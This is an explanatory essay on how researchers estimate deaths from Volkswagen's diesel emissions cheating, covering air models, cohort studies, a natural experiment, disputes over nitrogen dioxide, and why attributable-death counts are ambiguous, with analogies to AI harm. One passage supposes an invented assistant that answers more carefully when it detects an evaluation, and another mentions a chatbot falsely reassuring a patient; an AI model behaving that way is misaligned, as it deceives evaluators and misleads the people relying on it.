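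Chossière does not divide this factor of six between the two causes, but population density allows a rough estimate. The EU has nearly three times as many people per square kilometer as the United States without Alaska and Hawaii. If exposure rises in proportion to density, density explains a factor of about three and chemistry the remaining factor of two. This is only a guide, since national averages don't account for where people drive or which way the wind blows.

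Nitrogen oxides form fine particles with ammonia, but sulfur pollution uses up ammonia first. Europe has a lot of ammonia and relatively little sulfur, so more ammonia is left for the nitrogen oxides. Koo and colleagues (2013), whom Chossière cites, found that eastern China was the only region where fine-particle exposure was more sensitive to nitrogen oxides than in Europe. The American rate may be too low because Barrett and colleagues modeled the air with emissions from 2005. They note that American sulfur emissions have fallen since, which frees ammonia and makes each tonne of nitrogen oxides more harmful.

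Six times the exposure led to only about three times the deaths. (Chossière's text gives a factor of five per head of population, which does not follow from the published totals.) Differences in method explain at least part of the gap. Barrett's team used a concentration-response function from an American Cancer Society study that covers lung disease and lung cancer as well as heart disease, while the German study counted only cardiovascular deaths from particles. The American calculation gives about 65 deaths per million person-micrograms, and the German one about 40. Ozone widens this difference because the excess emissions raised it in the United States, adding about eight deaths, or 13% of the total, but lowered it in most places the German exhaust reached.

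Oldenkamp and colleagues assign 10.2 deaths to each kilotonne of excess emissions in Europe, while Chossière and colleagues assign 5.1. Both studies are about Volkswagens on the same continent, so population and chemistry cannot explain the difference. Oldenkamp's team multiplied the total excess by a fixed number of deaths per kilotonne, wherever the cars were driven. Chossière's team modeled where the exhaust went and who lived there. Their totals, 5,000 and 1,200 deaths, differ by a factor of about four. A factor of two comes from counting Europe instead of Germany, and the other factor of two comes from the disagreement over deaths per kilotonne.

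The study of ten carmaker groups gives little support for the possible explanation that Volkswagens elsewhere in Europe do more harm per tonne than those in Germany, because its rate for Volkswagens across Europe is 4.4 deaths per kilotonne. The same team used the same air model in both studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, modeling each place separately is the better method when the harm depends so much on location.

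Disagreement of this size is normal in the field. Barrett and colleagues reviewed earlier work on American road traffic and found that central estimates of deaths vary by about a factor of two between methods. In Europe, Jonson and colleagues (2017) estimated that excess diesel car emissions cause about 5,000 deaths a year. Chossière and colleagues later estimated 2,700, about 45% lower, and gave three reasons for the difference. They estimated less driving in eastern Europe than Jonson's team did, assumed lower emissions from older cars, and counted deaths from particular diseases, whereas Jonson's team applied one relative risk to deaths from all causes.

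The death count also depends on which road measurements a study uses. In the German study, which used 21 measurements, mostly from American cars, Volkswagens caused about 34 deaths per ten billion kilometers. In the study of ten groups, which used 49 European measurements of Volkswagens, the figure was 15. The fleets also differ, because the later study included Volkswagen diesels of all ages, with and without the cheating software. But most of the drop comes from lower excess emissions per kilometer, and only a little from fewer deaths per kilotonne.

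### Response functions and pollutants

Chossière and colleagues tested how much their total of 2,700 deaths depended on the choice of concentration-response function. They had used curves from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates causes of death worldwide. In these curves, each added microgram of fine particles raises the risk more in clean air than in dirty air. Replacing them with the log-linear function from the German study lowered the estimated deaths from particles by only 3%.

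Anenberg and colleagues used the same kind of curves and also counted children under five who die of lung infections. Their higher rate of 8.3 deaths per kilotonne probably has more to do with where the vehicles were, since many were in densely populated parts of China and India, but they also used a coarser air model.

The choice of ozone function had a larger effect. The fall in ozone prevented about 600 deaths under a newer function that covers heart disease, but only 18 under the older one that the German study had used. Switching to the older function raised the total from 2,700 to about 3,300, which explains most of the difference between the team's two European rates of 4 and 5.1 deaths per kilotonne.

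Nitrogen dioxide had by far the largest effect on the total. If the gas itself causes early deaths, which epidemiologists dispute, it adds 5,700 deaths to the 2015 total, bringing it to about 8,400, or 12 deaths per kilotonne instead of 4.

A direct effect of nitrogen dioxide on deaths is a likely reason for CREA's high total. If the ten groups' entire excess of 689 kilotonnes in 2015 had caused CREA's average of 7,750 deaths a year, each kilotonne would have caused about 11 deaths. That is more than twice the rate in either of Chossière's studies without the direct effect, but in line with their rates when it is included. CREA names both nitrogen dioxide and fine particles as ways traffic harms health, and its results include 98,000 new cases of childhood asthma. Differences in emissions data may also contribute, since CREA used roadside remote sensing to measure the exhaust of passing cars,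 while Chossière's team used portable equipment on far fewer cars.

### Which emissions count as misbehavior

Researchers who agreed on the emissions and on the deaths per tonne would still reach different totals if they subtracted different reference levels. The choice hardly matters for the American Volkswagens, which emitted 0.93 grams per kilometer on the road. Barrett's team subtracted the 0.019 grams per kilometer that the cars emitted in laboratory tests. Subtracting the American legal limit of 0.043 grams instead would have changed the excess by only about 3%.

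The choice of emissions limit matters much more for the German cars. Using the American limit instead of the European one would raise the estimate from 1,200 deaths to about 1,450, with the same emissions and the same people exposed.

CREA set its threshold at 2.1 times the legal limit, or about 0.38 grams for these cars. Counting only what they emitted above that level would give about 850 deaths. CREA calls this choice conservative because European regulators allowed that margin when they introduced road tests in 2017. A lower threshold would have raised its total.

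CREA also uses its threshold to identify cars that probably contain a defeat device. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because cars can exceed the limit for other reasons, including what Gill lists as poor maintenance, equipment failure, tampering by owners and inadequate official tests. Anenberg and colleagues attribute most of the worldwide excess to test procedures that legally allowed vehicles to emit more in normal driving. Their estimate of 38,000 deaths therefore mainly measures harm from weak rules, with a smaller, unknown share from cheating.

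On July 10, 2026, Britain's High Court ruled on what counts as a defeat device and on claims that Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën had fitted them to diesel cars. The judge, Sara Cockerill, wrote that she had "rejected most of the principal allegations" about the 20 sample vehicles at the trial, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). She ruled against the companies on some points, including one about a coolant temperature device in certain Mercedes cars, though she found that it had not made the emission controls less effective. About 1.6 million people have joined the lawsuits, and the ruling also applies to roughly 800,000 similar claims against other carmakers.

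The case depended largely on the definition of a defeat device. Cockerill held that the law covers only devices meant to detect the official test and change how the emission controls work in response. CREA's definition is much broader and includes software that weakens the controls in response to temperature, vehicle speed or engine speed. An engine that cleans its exhaust poorly in cold weather, whether or not it is being tested, could contain a defeat device under CREA's definition but not under Cockerill's.

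Lawyers for the vehicle owners bringing the claim said that courts elsewhere in Europe interpret the law more broadly. If they are right, the same engine could be unlawful in one country and lawful in another. They said they would ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). At the time of the ruling, a further trial was due to begin in October 2026 to decide the consequences of any breaches and whether the owners should receive damages.

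The ruling affects whether an excess counts as unlawful cheating, but not how much the cars emitted or how many people the exhaust harmed. Two days earlier, Mums for Lungs, the campaign group behind *The UK's continuing diesel scandal* (2026), had estimated that 7.1 million British diesel cars emit 48,700 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year above the legal limits. That figure would be the same if the carmakers had lost. The ruling does weaken the case, at least in Britain, for describing such emissions as the result of illegal devices.

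The numbers at stake are large. In the 2015 study, Renault, Peugeot-Citroën, Ford and Mercedes's parent company together account for about 1,240 of the 2,700 deaths. The court examined only a sample of their cars, so the ruling does not clear every model. But anyone who wanted to report the deaths from misbehavior in that year would have to decide whether to include these companies, and on what grounds. The same study supports at least three answers:

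| What counts as misbehavior | Early deaths in Europe, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the limit, by the company that admitted to cheating | 590 |
| Polluting more than the best manufacturer's cars of the same generation | 1,900 |
| Exceeding the limit, by any of the ten groups | 2,700 |

Even the first answer is too broad to measure only cheating, because it includes Volkswagens without the software. Volkswagen's cars caused 15 deaths per ten billion kilometers, while the average for all ten carmaking groups was 18. If Volkswagen's customers had bought an average diesel from the ten groups instead, the estimated number of deaths would have been slightly higher, although the estimates are too uncertain to be sure whether deaths would have risen or fallen.

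A count of harm from misbehavior, whether by software that controls an engine or software that gives advice, therefore needs an agreed definition of misbehavior first. The invented assistant described earlier caused ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 people than the best available model. Suppose two of the ten occurred because it answered more carefully when it detected an evaluation, three because a faulty update took it below the developer's stated standard, and five because the developer openly chose a cheaper model. Among ten million users, that is 20,000 wrong decisions from deception, 50,000 from deception and broken promises together, or 100,000 from everything a better model would have avoided. More data would make each figure more precise but would not bring the figures closer together.

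## Cohort studies and natural experiments on exhaust and health

Every modelled death count depends on a risk per microgram that researchers took from studies of other people breathing other pollution. They had no choice, because the deaths from the Volkswagens are too few to show up in death records. The 59 American deaths that Barrett and colleagues estimated fell in a period when about 20 million Americans died, and the national total often changes by tens of thousands from one year to the next. The German cars' share of European deaths was also far too small to see. (A later section works out how many people a study needs to detect a small effect.)

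*The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health* (Alexander and Schwandt, 2019) points out that the American counts of 46 and 59 are based on correlations between pollution and deaths. If something other than pollution explains those correlations, the counts are wrong, however carefully the researchers measured the exhaust.

### How a cohort study measures the risk

In a cohort study, researchers enroll a large group of people, record their habits and where they live, and follow them for years to see who dies. The best-known one for air pollution began in 1982, when the American Cancer Society enrolled about 1.2 million adults aged 30 or over and asked them about smoking, diet, alcohol, weight, education and exposure to harmful substances at work.

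Pope and colleagues (2002) linked about 500,000 of these people to readings of fine particles in their metropolitan area and to deaths through 1998. Everyone in the same area received the same exposure value, whether they lived beside a highway or a park. The researchers then fitted a model of this form:

death rate = ordinary rate at that age × exp(βx + γz)

Here x is the concentration of fine particles, z stands for smoking and the other answers, and a computer finds the β and γ that best fit the observed deaths. In effect, the model compares smokers in dirty cities with smokers of the same age in clean ones. β is the same kind of slope that Chossière's team used in RR = exp(βΔC). Pope and colleagues found that each extra 10 µg/m³ was associated with about 4% more deaths from all causes, 6% more from heart and lung disease, and 8% more from lung cancer.

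*Long-term air pollution exposure and cardio-respiratory mortality* (Hoek, Krishnan and colleagues, 2013) pooled the results of many such cohorts. It found 6% more deaths from all causes for each additional 10 µg/m³ of fine particles (95% range 4% to 8%). Chossière's 11% for cardiovascular deaths comes from the same review. Britain's Committee on the Medical Effects of Air Pollutants (COMEAP) had earlier relied on Pope's study alone. COMEAP notes that combining studies gives a more precise figure, but that the range around it leaves out other uncertainties in interpreting the evidence. If all the cohorts share a flaw, pooling them narrows the range without correcting the flaw.

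Some later cohorts estimate exposure at each person's home and reach further back. Hansell, Ghosh and colleagues modelled the air at the homes of 367,658 people in *Historic air pollution exposure and long-term mortality risks in England and Wales* (2016). People who had lived with more smoke in 1971 still had a slightly higher risk of death decades later. This is some evidence for delayed harm, though many of them probably went on living in dirtier places, so later exposure could explain part of the difference.

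### Whether something else explains the deaths

A 6% effect is small enough that confounding alone could produce it. Suppose smokers die at twice the rate of nonsmokers, and 25% of people smoke in a clean city but 32.5% in a dirty one. The dirty city's death rate would then be 1.325 ÷ 1.25, or 1.06 times as high, even if its air harmed nobody. Cohort researchers adjust for smoking, but a questionnaire cannot cover everything about how rich and poor people live.

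COMEAP's *Associations of long-term average concentrations of nitrogen dioxide with mortality* (2018) reports that studies with information on each person's smoking and social status tended to find smaller effects than studies with only neighborhood averages. This gives some reason for concern, because poor adjustment for confounding would produce that pattern.

Defenders of the cohort results reply that a hidden confounder would have to vary with pollution in many countries with different habits and patterns of wealth. They add that errors in assigning people's exposure usually shrink rather than exaggerate the difference between the "clean" and "dirty" groups, because each group then contains some people who belong in the other. In 2009 COMEAP judged that the link between deaths and the pollution mixture containing fine particles was almost certainly causal, but allowed a small possibility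 that an unidentified confounder explained some or all of it.

The EPA's *Integrated Science Assessment for Oxides of Nitrogen* (2026), a draft published for outside review in July, reports that errors in measuring exposure generally make effects look smaller than they are. It also notes that nitrogen dioxide tends to be higher where there is more traffic noise and less green space, either of which might affect health. Nobody knows how much measurement error and confounding distort the results well enough to say that they cancel out.

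### Whether the line stays straight at low concentrations

The death counts depend on the assumption that risk is proportional to exposure, even for the average of 0.011 µg/m³ that the German Volkswagens added. A skeptic might say that the body copes with small doses and that the true risk from so small an addition is zero.

Even if fine particles were harmless below some threshold, a small addition could still do harm, because people breathe it on top of existing pollution. Suppose the threshold is 5 µg/m³. Someone who breathes 4 is unaffected by another 0.011, but someone who already breathes 12 bears the full added risk. People also differ in how much they can tolerate, so in a population of millions a small addition will push a few past their own limit. The diesel death counts therefore depend on how steeply risk rises with exposure at ordinary European concentrations, which researchers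 have studied directly.

Di and colleagues (2017) followed about 61 million older Americans through the records of Medicare, the public insurance program for people over 65. Deaths rose by about 7% for each additional 10 µg/m³ of fine particles across all concentrations, and by about 14% where concentrations stayed below 12 µg/m³. If particles were harmless below some threshold, the increase should have been smaller at low concentrations. Medicare's records contain nothing on smoking, so the study is better evidence of how deaths vary with particle concentration than of whether the particles cause them.

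A threshold affects an estimate of the deaths from all pollution much more than an estimate of the deaths from a small addition. COMEAP found no sign of a threshold for nitrogen dioxide, and cohorts where levels went as low as 5 µg/m³ showed associations, but few studies had tested for one. The committee's members disagreed about whether it was reasonable to extend the association to zero, so they calculated Britain's deaths for 2013 both ways. The result was equivalent to 28,000 to 36,000 deaths when they extended it to zero, and 16,000 to 19,000 when they stopped at the lowest concentrations studied.

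EPA's 2026 draft again reports no sign of a threshold, but this finding rests on only a few studies of hospital visits for asthma after short exposures to nitrogen dioxide. These studies give indirect support for a linear relationship between particle exposure and deaths. Uncertainty about effects at low concentrations is also relevant to EPA's 2026 change in how it counts the benefits of cleaner air, which a later section describes.

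### Whether nitrogen dioxide itself kills

If nitrogen dioxide directly causes deaths, the German death count would roughly double and the 2015 count for ten carmaker groups would roughly triple. In May 2015 the British environment ministry asked COMEAP how to estimate the number of lives that cutting nitrogen dioxide would save. After three years of work, its members failed to agree, which had not happened before in the committee's more than twenty years.

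They did agree on the raw association. Across eleven pooled results, deaths were 2.3% higher for each additional 10 µg/m³ of nitrogen dioxide (95% range 0.8% to 3.7%). The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain.

Traffic emits nitrogen dioxide together with soot, ultrafine particles and other pollutants, so people who breathe more of one usually breathe more of all, which makes their effects hard to separate. In some European studies the correlation between pollutants exceeds 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Statisticians can put two pollutants into the same model, which in effect compares people who breathe similar amounts of particles but different amounts of nitrogen dioxide. When the two are closely correlated, there are few such people to compare. If researchers also measure nitrogen dioxide more accurately than soot, the model's estimate for nitrogen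 dioxide may include harm caused by soot.

Most of the committee thought they could still make a rough estimate. They reduced the 2.3% by about a fifth to remove the effect of particles, relying on the four cohorts they considered least prone to bias. They judged it plausible that nitrogen dioxide itself caused 30% to 70% of what remained, with other traffic pollutants causing the rest. That left 25% to 55% of the original figure, or about 0.6% to 1.3% more deaths for each 10 µg/m³. The report calls such an estimate "informed speculation", since no study had measured nitrogen dioxide's share of the remaining effect.

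Three committee members, Ross Anderson, Robert Maynard and Richard Atkinson, dissented. Atkinson had carried out the committee's review of the cohort studies. The three considered the evidence too weak to conclude that long-term exposure to nitrogen dioxide causes deaths, and the two-pollutant models too uncertain to separate its effects from those of particles. One of their reasons was that most of the added deaths in the American Cancer Society cohort were cardiovascular, but toxicologists have little evidence that nitrogen dioxide damages the heart. They also expected published death counts to mislead the public, even with caveats.

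The majority answered that chance was a less likely explanation because the association was stronger in vulnerable groups and in most of the studies that looked separately at heart and lung deaths. The association had also remained after adjustment for particles in some studies where the two pollutants were less closely correlated. A large English cohort had found a stronger link with respiratory deaths than with cardiovascular ones, which fits the gas's known effects on the lungs.

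Both camps accepted the unadjusted 2.3% for judging policies that reduce traffic pollution as a whole, because those judgments don't depend on which pollutant does the damage. The figure doesn't suit the Volkswagen case, where the software mainly increased nitrogen oxides. Estimating the diesel deaths requires the effect of nitrogen dioxide alone, which the committee could not agree on. If Chossière's 1,300 additional deaths rest on an unadjusted coefficient, the majority's range would reduce them to between about 330 and 720, while the dissenters would leave those deaths out of the count.

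The evidence has since become firmer for asthma but not for deaths. In the 2026 draft, EPA classifies the link between long-term exposure and respiratory disease as causal, up from "likely to be causal" in 2016. For short exposures, it can draw on experiments in which breathing nitrogen dioxide alone made the airways of volunteers with asthma more reactive. It rates the evidence on deaths as "suggestive" at best, meaning that chance or confounding might still explain the findings.

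### Cheating cars as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is a real event that varies people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health, which lets researchers compare groups fairly. Alexander and Schwandt realized that the emissions cheating had created one. Between 2008 and 2015, Americans bought about 550,000 Volkswagen diesels with the cheating software and 60,000 Fiat Chrysler diesels that the EPA later accused of using similar software. Some counties received many of these cars and others few. Because the public did not know how much the cars polluted, people did not move away or keep children indoors to avoid them.

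Comparing counties at a single moment would have given the wrong answer. The buyers tended to live in wealthy places, where mothers smoked less and had heavier babies, so the dirtiest diesels would have looked good for infants. The economists therefore compared each county with itself over time. In simplified form, their equation is:

outcome = β₁D + β₂G + county effect + month effect + other local characteristics

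D is the number of cheating diesels per 1,000 cars, and G is the number of gasoline versions of the same models. The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, and the month effect removes nationwide trends. Suppose one county goes from zero to two cheating diesels per 1,000 cars while its share of underweight babies rises from 6.00% to 6.14%. In a second county, which gets none, the share falls from 7.00% to 6.90%. If the first county had followed the same trend as the second, its share would have fallen to 5.90%, so the cheating diesels account for 0.24 percentage points, or 0.12 for each one per 1,000 cars.

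The real estimate in Alexander and Schwandt's working paper was also 0.12 points. They used registrations of every car, records of every American birth, and the air monitor with the most readings in each county. The final results appeared in Alexander and Schwandt (2022), the published version under the same title, except that the asthma figure here comes from the working paper:

| Outcome | Change for each additional cheating diesel per 1,000 cars |
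|---|---|
| Fine particles | +2.0% |
| All particles up to 10 micrometers | +2.2% |
| Ozone | +1.3% |
| Babies weighing under 2,500 grams | +1.9% |
| Deaths in infancy | +1.7% |
| Emergency visits for asthma, ages 0 to 4, in five states | +8.0% |

The best check on these results was a comparison with the gasoline versions, which sold in similar places for similar prices but had no cheating software. If a taste for new German cars, or some other trait of the people who wanted them, explained the underweight babies, sales of the gasoline versions should have been linked to underweight babies too. They were linked to neither more pollution nor lower birth weight. The economists also checked whether different kinds of mothers were giving birth as the diesels spread. The only clear change was a slight increase in mothers with college degrees, which should have improved birth weights. Birth weights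 were not already worsening before the diesels arrived, and the effect grew as more diesels were sold.

The effects were about as large in counties that met the EPA's limit for fine particles as in those that did not, which supports a linear relationship between concentration and harm at ordinary levels. But the study cannot settle the dispute over nitrogen dioxide. Average levels of the gas did not rise significantly where the cheating diesels spread, though only 232 counties had a monitor for it in 2015.

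Together, these checks make a strong case that the hidden excess harmed children, but how much is less certain. The working paper describes one additional cheating diesel per 1,000 cars as a 10% rise in car exhaust, because it emits as much nitrogen oxide as about 100 gasoline cars. That comparison uses new gasoline cars, and most cars on the road are older and dirtier, so the true rise must be smaller than 10%.

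The natural experiment found a far larger increase in fine particles than the atmospheric models predict. Barrett's team calculated a total exposure of 0.78 million person-micrograms, which averages about 0.0005 µg/m³ over eight years for each American over 30. In the natural experiment, one cheating diesel per 1,000 cars added about 0.16 µg/m³, and the average over the period was slightly under one per 1,000. That is roughly 300 times as much particle pollution from nearly the same cars. A coarse air model can miss high concentrations near roads, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

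The location of the pollution is puzzling too. Barrett expected particles to form 100 kilometers or more from the cars, but the working paper found no significant increase from cheating diesels in neighboring counties, though few counties had the data for this test. This result would fit either pollution that stays close to the cars or some local change that accompanied the diesels but not their gasoline versions. *Air Pollution Kills* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the finding "hard to believe yet also hard to dismiss", which still seems fair.

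If the results are correct, the modelled death counts are much too low. The working paper attributes 38,611 underweight births to the cars, or 1.7% of the national total. The same calculation with the published figure for infant deaths attributes to the cars about 1.5% of the roughly 200,000 American infant deaths in those years, or about 3,000 deaths. That is about fifty times Barrett's count of 59, which included only adults. The calculation is rough, and any exaggeration in the original estimate would inflate its result too.

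Alexander and Schwandt argue that correlational studies understate the harm because they measure exposure badly. Using their own method, they estimated a loss of 31 grams in birth weight for each added microgram of fine particles, compared with 4.4 grams from a simple correlation in the same data. If the adult cohorts understate the risk by a similar factor, the counts of 59 and 1,200 are several times too low. But the larger estimate assumes that the diesels affected babies only through the measured particles. If another pollutant from the diesels also harmed them, the 31 grams would wrongly include that harm.

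Neither version of the study measured adult deaths. The emergency records excluded patients whom hospitals then admitted, so they missed most heart attacks and strokes. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research (2019), the economists planned to study adult death rates later. A result for babies cannot replace a result for adults, because birth weight reflects about nine months of exposure, while heart disease can take decades to develop. The adult death counts therefore still depend on the cohort studies.

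## What a count of attributable deaths can and cannot mean

Even perfect data on death rates are not enough to determine how many people died earlier because of an exposure, as the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland proved in 1989. If the cohort studies were exactly right about the risk per microgram of fine particles, and researchers knew what every European breathed, the estimate of 1,200 early deaths from the German Volkswagens would contain no measurement error. The number of people whose lives the cars shortened could still be somewhat lower or very much higher. This problem is separate from confounding, and it remains even if pollution certainly kills.

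### Three people and two explanations

Three people would die at 80, 81 and 82 in clean air. In polluted air, the deaths fall at 79, 80 and 81. At least two explanations fit:

| | Age at death in clean air | In polluted air, if everyone loses a year | In polluted air, if one person loses three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| Ben | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| Clara | 82 | 81 | 79 |
| *Life-years lost* | | 3 | 3 |
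| *Early deaths* | | 3 | 1 |

Both polluted columns contain the same three ages, so the death records would look the same under either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to know when Clara would have died in clean air, and nobody can observe that once she has lived in polluted air. Studying three million people doesn't help, because both explanations would fit the larger numbers equally well. *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* (Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues, 2020) points out that a randomized trial wouldn't help either. A trial makes the two groups comparable, but each person is still in only one of them.

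The researcher can still calculate the total loss from the records. The ages at death add up to 243 years in clean air and 240 in polluted air, so the total loss is three years no matter how the researcher matches the two lists.

They also set a minimum for the number of early deaths. At age 79 and a half, all three people would be alive in clean air, but only two are alive in polluted air, so at least one died early. In a larger population, the minimum is the largest gap at any age between the number of people who would be alive in clean air and the number alive in polluted air, and the maximum is the whole population.

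### Extra cases and hastened cases

The same problem arises for diseases. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, but only 18 would have without the radiation. The attributable fraction is 6 ÷ 24, or 25%.

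The radiation may have caused six of the leukemias and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought all 24 forward by five years, in which case 18 of the men would still have fallen ill within the 20 years, but later, and the other six would have fallen ill after the 20 years ended. The study would find 24 cases instead of 18 either way, but the radiation harmed six men under the first explanation and all 24 under the second.

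The attributable fraction here counts only the six extra cases, which would not have occurred within the 20 years without the exposure. It leaves out any hastened cases, which would have occurred by then but came sooner because of the exposure. Over a long enough period, a count of extra deaths falls to zero even for the deadliest exposure. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. Rabies killed all of them, but they would all have died within 120 years of infection even without it.

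### The dispute over the European guidance

Two German researchers started a public argument when they applied this point to guidance from the World Health Organization's European office. The guidance recommends concentration-response functions for estimating the harm from air pollution. The team that wrote it, led by Marie-Eve Héroux, also published an article that forecast 340,000 premature deaths in 2020.

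Morfeld and Erren (2016), in *Quantifying the health impacts of ambient air pollutants*, objected that one cannot calculate the number of premature deaths from a relative risk. They said the usual calculation gives the number of extra cases, which can differ substantially from the number of people who die early. Morfeld worked at an institute belonging to Evonik Industries, a chemical company that might prefer lower estimates of harm from pollution. But anyone can check the mathematics, by which the number of people who die early could be much higher than the number of extra cases, as well as lower.

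Héroux, Brunekreef and colleagues argued in their first reply, *Response to “Quantifying the health impacts of ambient air pollutants”* (2016), that the distinction matters for particular diseases but not for deaths from all causes. Everyone eventually dies, so pollution can only bring deaths forward, not create extra ones. They concluded that the formula correctly counts the deaths brought forward.

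The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. In the three-person example, too, everyone eventually dies and pollution can only bring deaths forward, yet the number of early deaths could be one or three. A clean-air comparison group shows how many people would have died by a given age in clean air, not how many deaths pollution left untouched, as the reply assumes. Some of those people may have died sooner in the polluted air. The reply also quotes a passage that counts against it, in which Greenland wrote that every survivor of the atomic bombs in Japan might have lost some life to the exposure. If so, all of their deaths came early, whatever the relative risk.

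In a second letter, *Premature deaths attributed to ambient air pollutants* (2017), Morfeld and Erren used the Robins–Greenland proof to calculate how far off the formula could be. If an exposure multiplies the death rate by the same factor at every age, the smallest possible share of deaths that came early is

(RR − 1) ÷ RR^(RR ÷ (RR − 1))

This is the widest gap between the two groups of survivors, as in the three-person example, expressed as a share of the population. The guidance used a relative risk of 1.064 for each additional 10 µg/m³ of fine particles, which gives

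0.064 ÷ 1.064^16.6 ≈ 0.023

The letter prints 0.028, apparently by mistake, since its other figures fit 0.023. The usual formula gives 0.064 ÷ 1.064, or 0.060. So if 1,000 people breathe the extra particles all their lives, the formula attributes 60 of their deaths to the pollution, but the number who died early because of it could be anything from 23 to 1,000. As a count of those early deaths, 60 could be about 2.6 times too high or 17 times too low. The usual 95% range doesn't include this uncertainty, because it covers only uncertainty in the relative risk.

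In the second reply, *Response to: Premature deaths attributed to ambient air pollutants* (2017), Héroux, Anderson and colleagues accepted that the formula can understate or overstate the number of cases. They still called the result a "reasonable albeit ambiguous estimate" but said that years of life lost was the better measure. They added that they had never meant the deaths to be individually identifiable, and that the 340,000 figure came from a European Commission report. Several of them had served on COMEAP, which had written in 2010 that many more people probably share the burden than the formula counts.

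By then the two sides agreed on most of the substance, since Morfeld and Erren also preferred years of life lost. Their mathematical point was correct, and the first reply was wrong to deny it. But the guidance was mainly about the risk per microgram, which the objection does not affect. Morfeld and Erren later repeated the objection in *Estimates of burden from air pollution may be severely biased* (2020), and a different group, Lelieveld, Pozzer and colleagues, rejected it in *Inappropriate evaluation of methodology and biases by P. Morfeld and TC Erren* (2020).

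### Eleven years each or twenty minutes each

Chossière's team estimated that the German Volkswagens shortened Europeans' lives by a total of 13,000 years. That could mean that 1,200 people lost about 11 years each. It could also mean that each of the roughly 340 million people over 30 in the EU lost about 20 minutes. We cannot tell from death rates which of these happened, or whether the loss was distributed in some way between them.

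The lower limit is less of a problem here than in the example of the 1,000 people, because the cars' excess emissions lasted eight years rather than a lifetime. Fewer of the people who died early would have died anyway by the end of those eight years, so the smallest possible number of early deaths is closer to 1,200. The upper limit is still almost everyone exposed.

Some epidemiologists think the truth is nearer the upper end. Brunekreef, Miller and Hurley argue in *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved* that pollution which merely contributes to chronic disease probably contributes to the death of everyone who breathes it, though more for some than others. This is plausible for heart disease, but it is a judgment about biology that death records cannot confirm.

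Brunekreef and colleagues also warn against reading a count of attributable deaths as the number that cleaner air would prevent every year. Cleaner air postpones deaths, and the lasting gain is that people live longer. The annual number of deaths falls at first, then rises again as the people who were spared grow older and die.

We also cannot add up the counts for different causes, because the same death can appear in more than one count. Greenland and Robins note that some lung cancers occur only because a person both smoked and breathed asbestos. Each of these cancers counts once for tobacco and again for asbestos, so if ten people die this way, the two counts add up to twenty. An AI estimate could have the same overlap if a patient was harmed only because a chatbot falsely reassured them and the clinic also had a long waiting list.

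### What the data can still support

The objection does not apply to the total of years lost. Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, shows this with imaginary pairs of identical twins, one exposed and one not. The usual calculation multiplies the additional deaths at each age by the remaining life expectancy, and it gives the correct total. The proof assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike and that the exposure never lengthens a life.

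The total years lost cannot be split by age or cause of death. In the table above, the person who died at 79 lost one year under the first explanation and three under the second. If that death was a heart attack and the other two were cancers, heart attacks account for either a third of the lost years or all of them. Morfeld's life tables for uranium miners show that the resulting errors can be fairly extreme. The Volkswagen study's average of 11 years per death has a similar weakness, because researchers can estimate the total years lost but not the number of victims to divide it by.

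Morfeld later made the broader claim that most mainstream research on the burden of disease is "scientifically unjustified". The statistician Andrew Gelman published the claim on a blog as *Be careful when estimating years of life lost* (2020), and replied that healthy years were still a good unit and the problem was how researchers estimate them. Morfeld's proof supports that narrower criticism, because it shows that the total is sound.

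Putting a price on the harm does not require knowing the number of victims either. Hammitt's *Premature deaths, statistical lives, and the economic value of mortality risk* bases the value on what people would pay for small cuts in their own risk before anyone knows who will die, so the value does not depend on how many deaths the hazard hastened. On this view, the 1,200 deaths are a sum of small added risks, and the €3.5 billion value that Chossière's team assigned to them can still be used.

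Hammitt and colleagues add that the average added risk is enough to set the value only if nobody can tell who faces more of it. If doctors could show that people with heart disease bore most of the risk from exhaust, the value could change, because those people might pay more or less than others for the same reduction in risk. In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, Nielsen, Chilton and McDonald (2026) propose basing the prices that economists put on lives, life-years and healthy years on gains in life expectancy, which researchers can estimate.

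For some decisions, a count of extra cases is the right measure. Greenland and Robins mention a drug given to women in labor. It matters whether a death occurs before the end of the delivery, but not whether it happens a few minutes earlier or later during the delivery. Planners who need to know how many more patients to expect over the next five years also need this count.

Even a perfect count of the people harmed could mislead, because it gives the loss of an hour of life the same weight as the loss of a lifetime. Tay-Sachs disease usually kills in early childhood, while people with the gene for Huntington's disease usually live well into adulthood, yet each condition hastens death for nearly everyone who has it. Greenland and Robins do not conclude that years lost are always the better measure. A society may care how many homeless people freeze to death, even if some would soon have died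 of alcoholism.

### Counting the people an AI system has harmed

The same limit applies to harm from AI when that harm is a matter of degree or delay. Suppose a biased lender charges three members of a group €600, €700 and €800 in interest, and a fair one would have charged them €500, €600 and €700, in some order. Each may have paid €100 too much, or the one who paid €800 may have been due to pay €500 while the other two paid the right amount. A study that compares their charges with those of similar borrowers elsewhere can show that the group lost €300, but not how many of its members lost anything.

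Bad medical advice often does harm through delay, much as pollution does. If a large trial found that users had lost 2,000 healthy years because of a faulty assistant, 2,000 people might have lost a year each, or 100,000 people about a week each. The total would be enough to decide whether a correction was worth its cost, but not to claim that there were 2,000 victims.

Yes-or-no decisions allow a better estimate. The invented credit score described earlier wrongly refused 120 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants from one group. Suppose a corrected system would have refused 100. If the bias helped no one in the group, it harmed exactly 20 of every 1,000. But a flawed system may also approve people whom the corrected one would refuse. In the extreme case, the two systems refuse entirely different people, so the flaw harmed 120 and helped 100. The difference in refusals is 20 per 1,000 in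 both cases.

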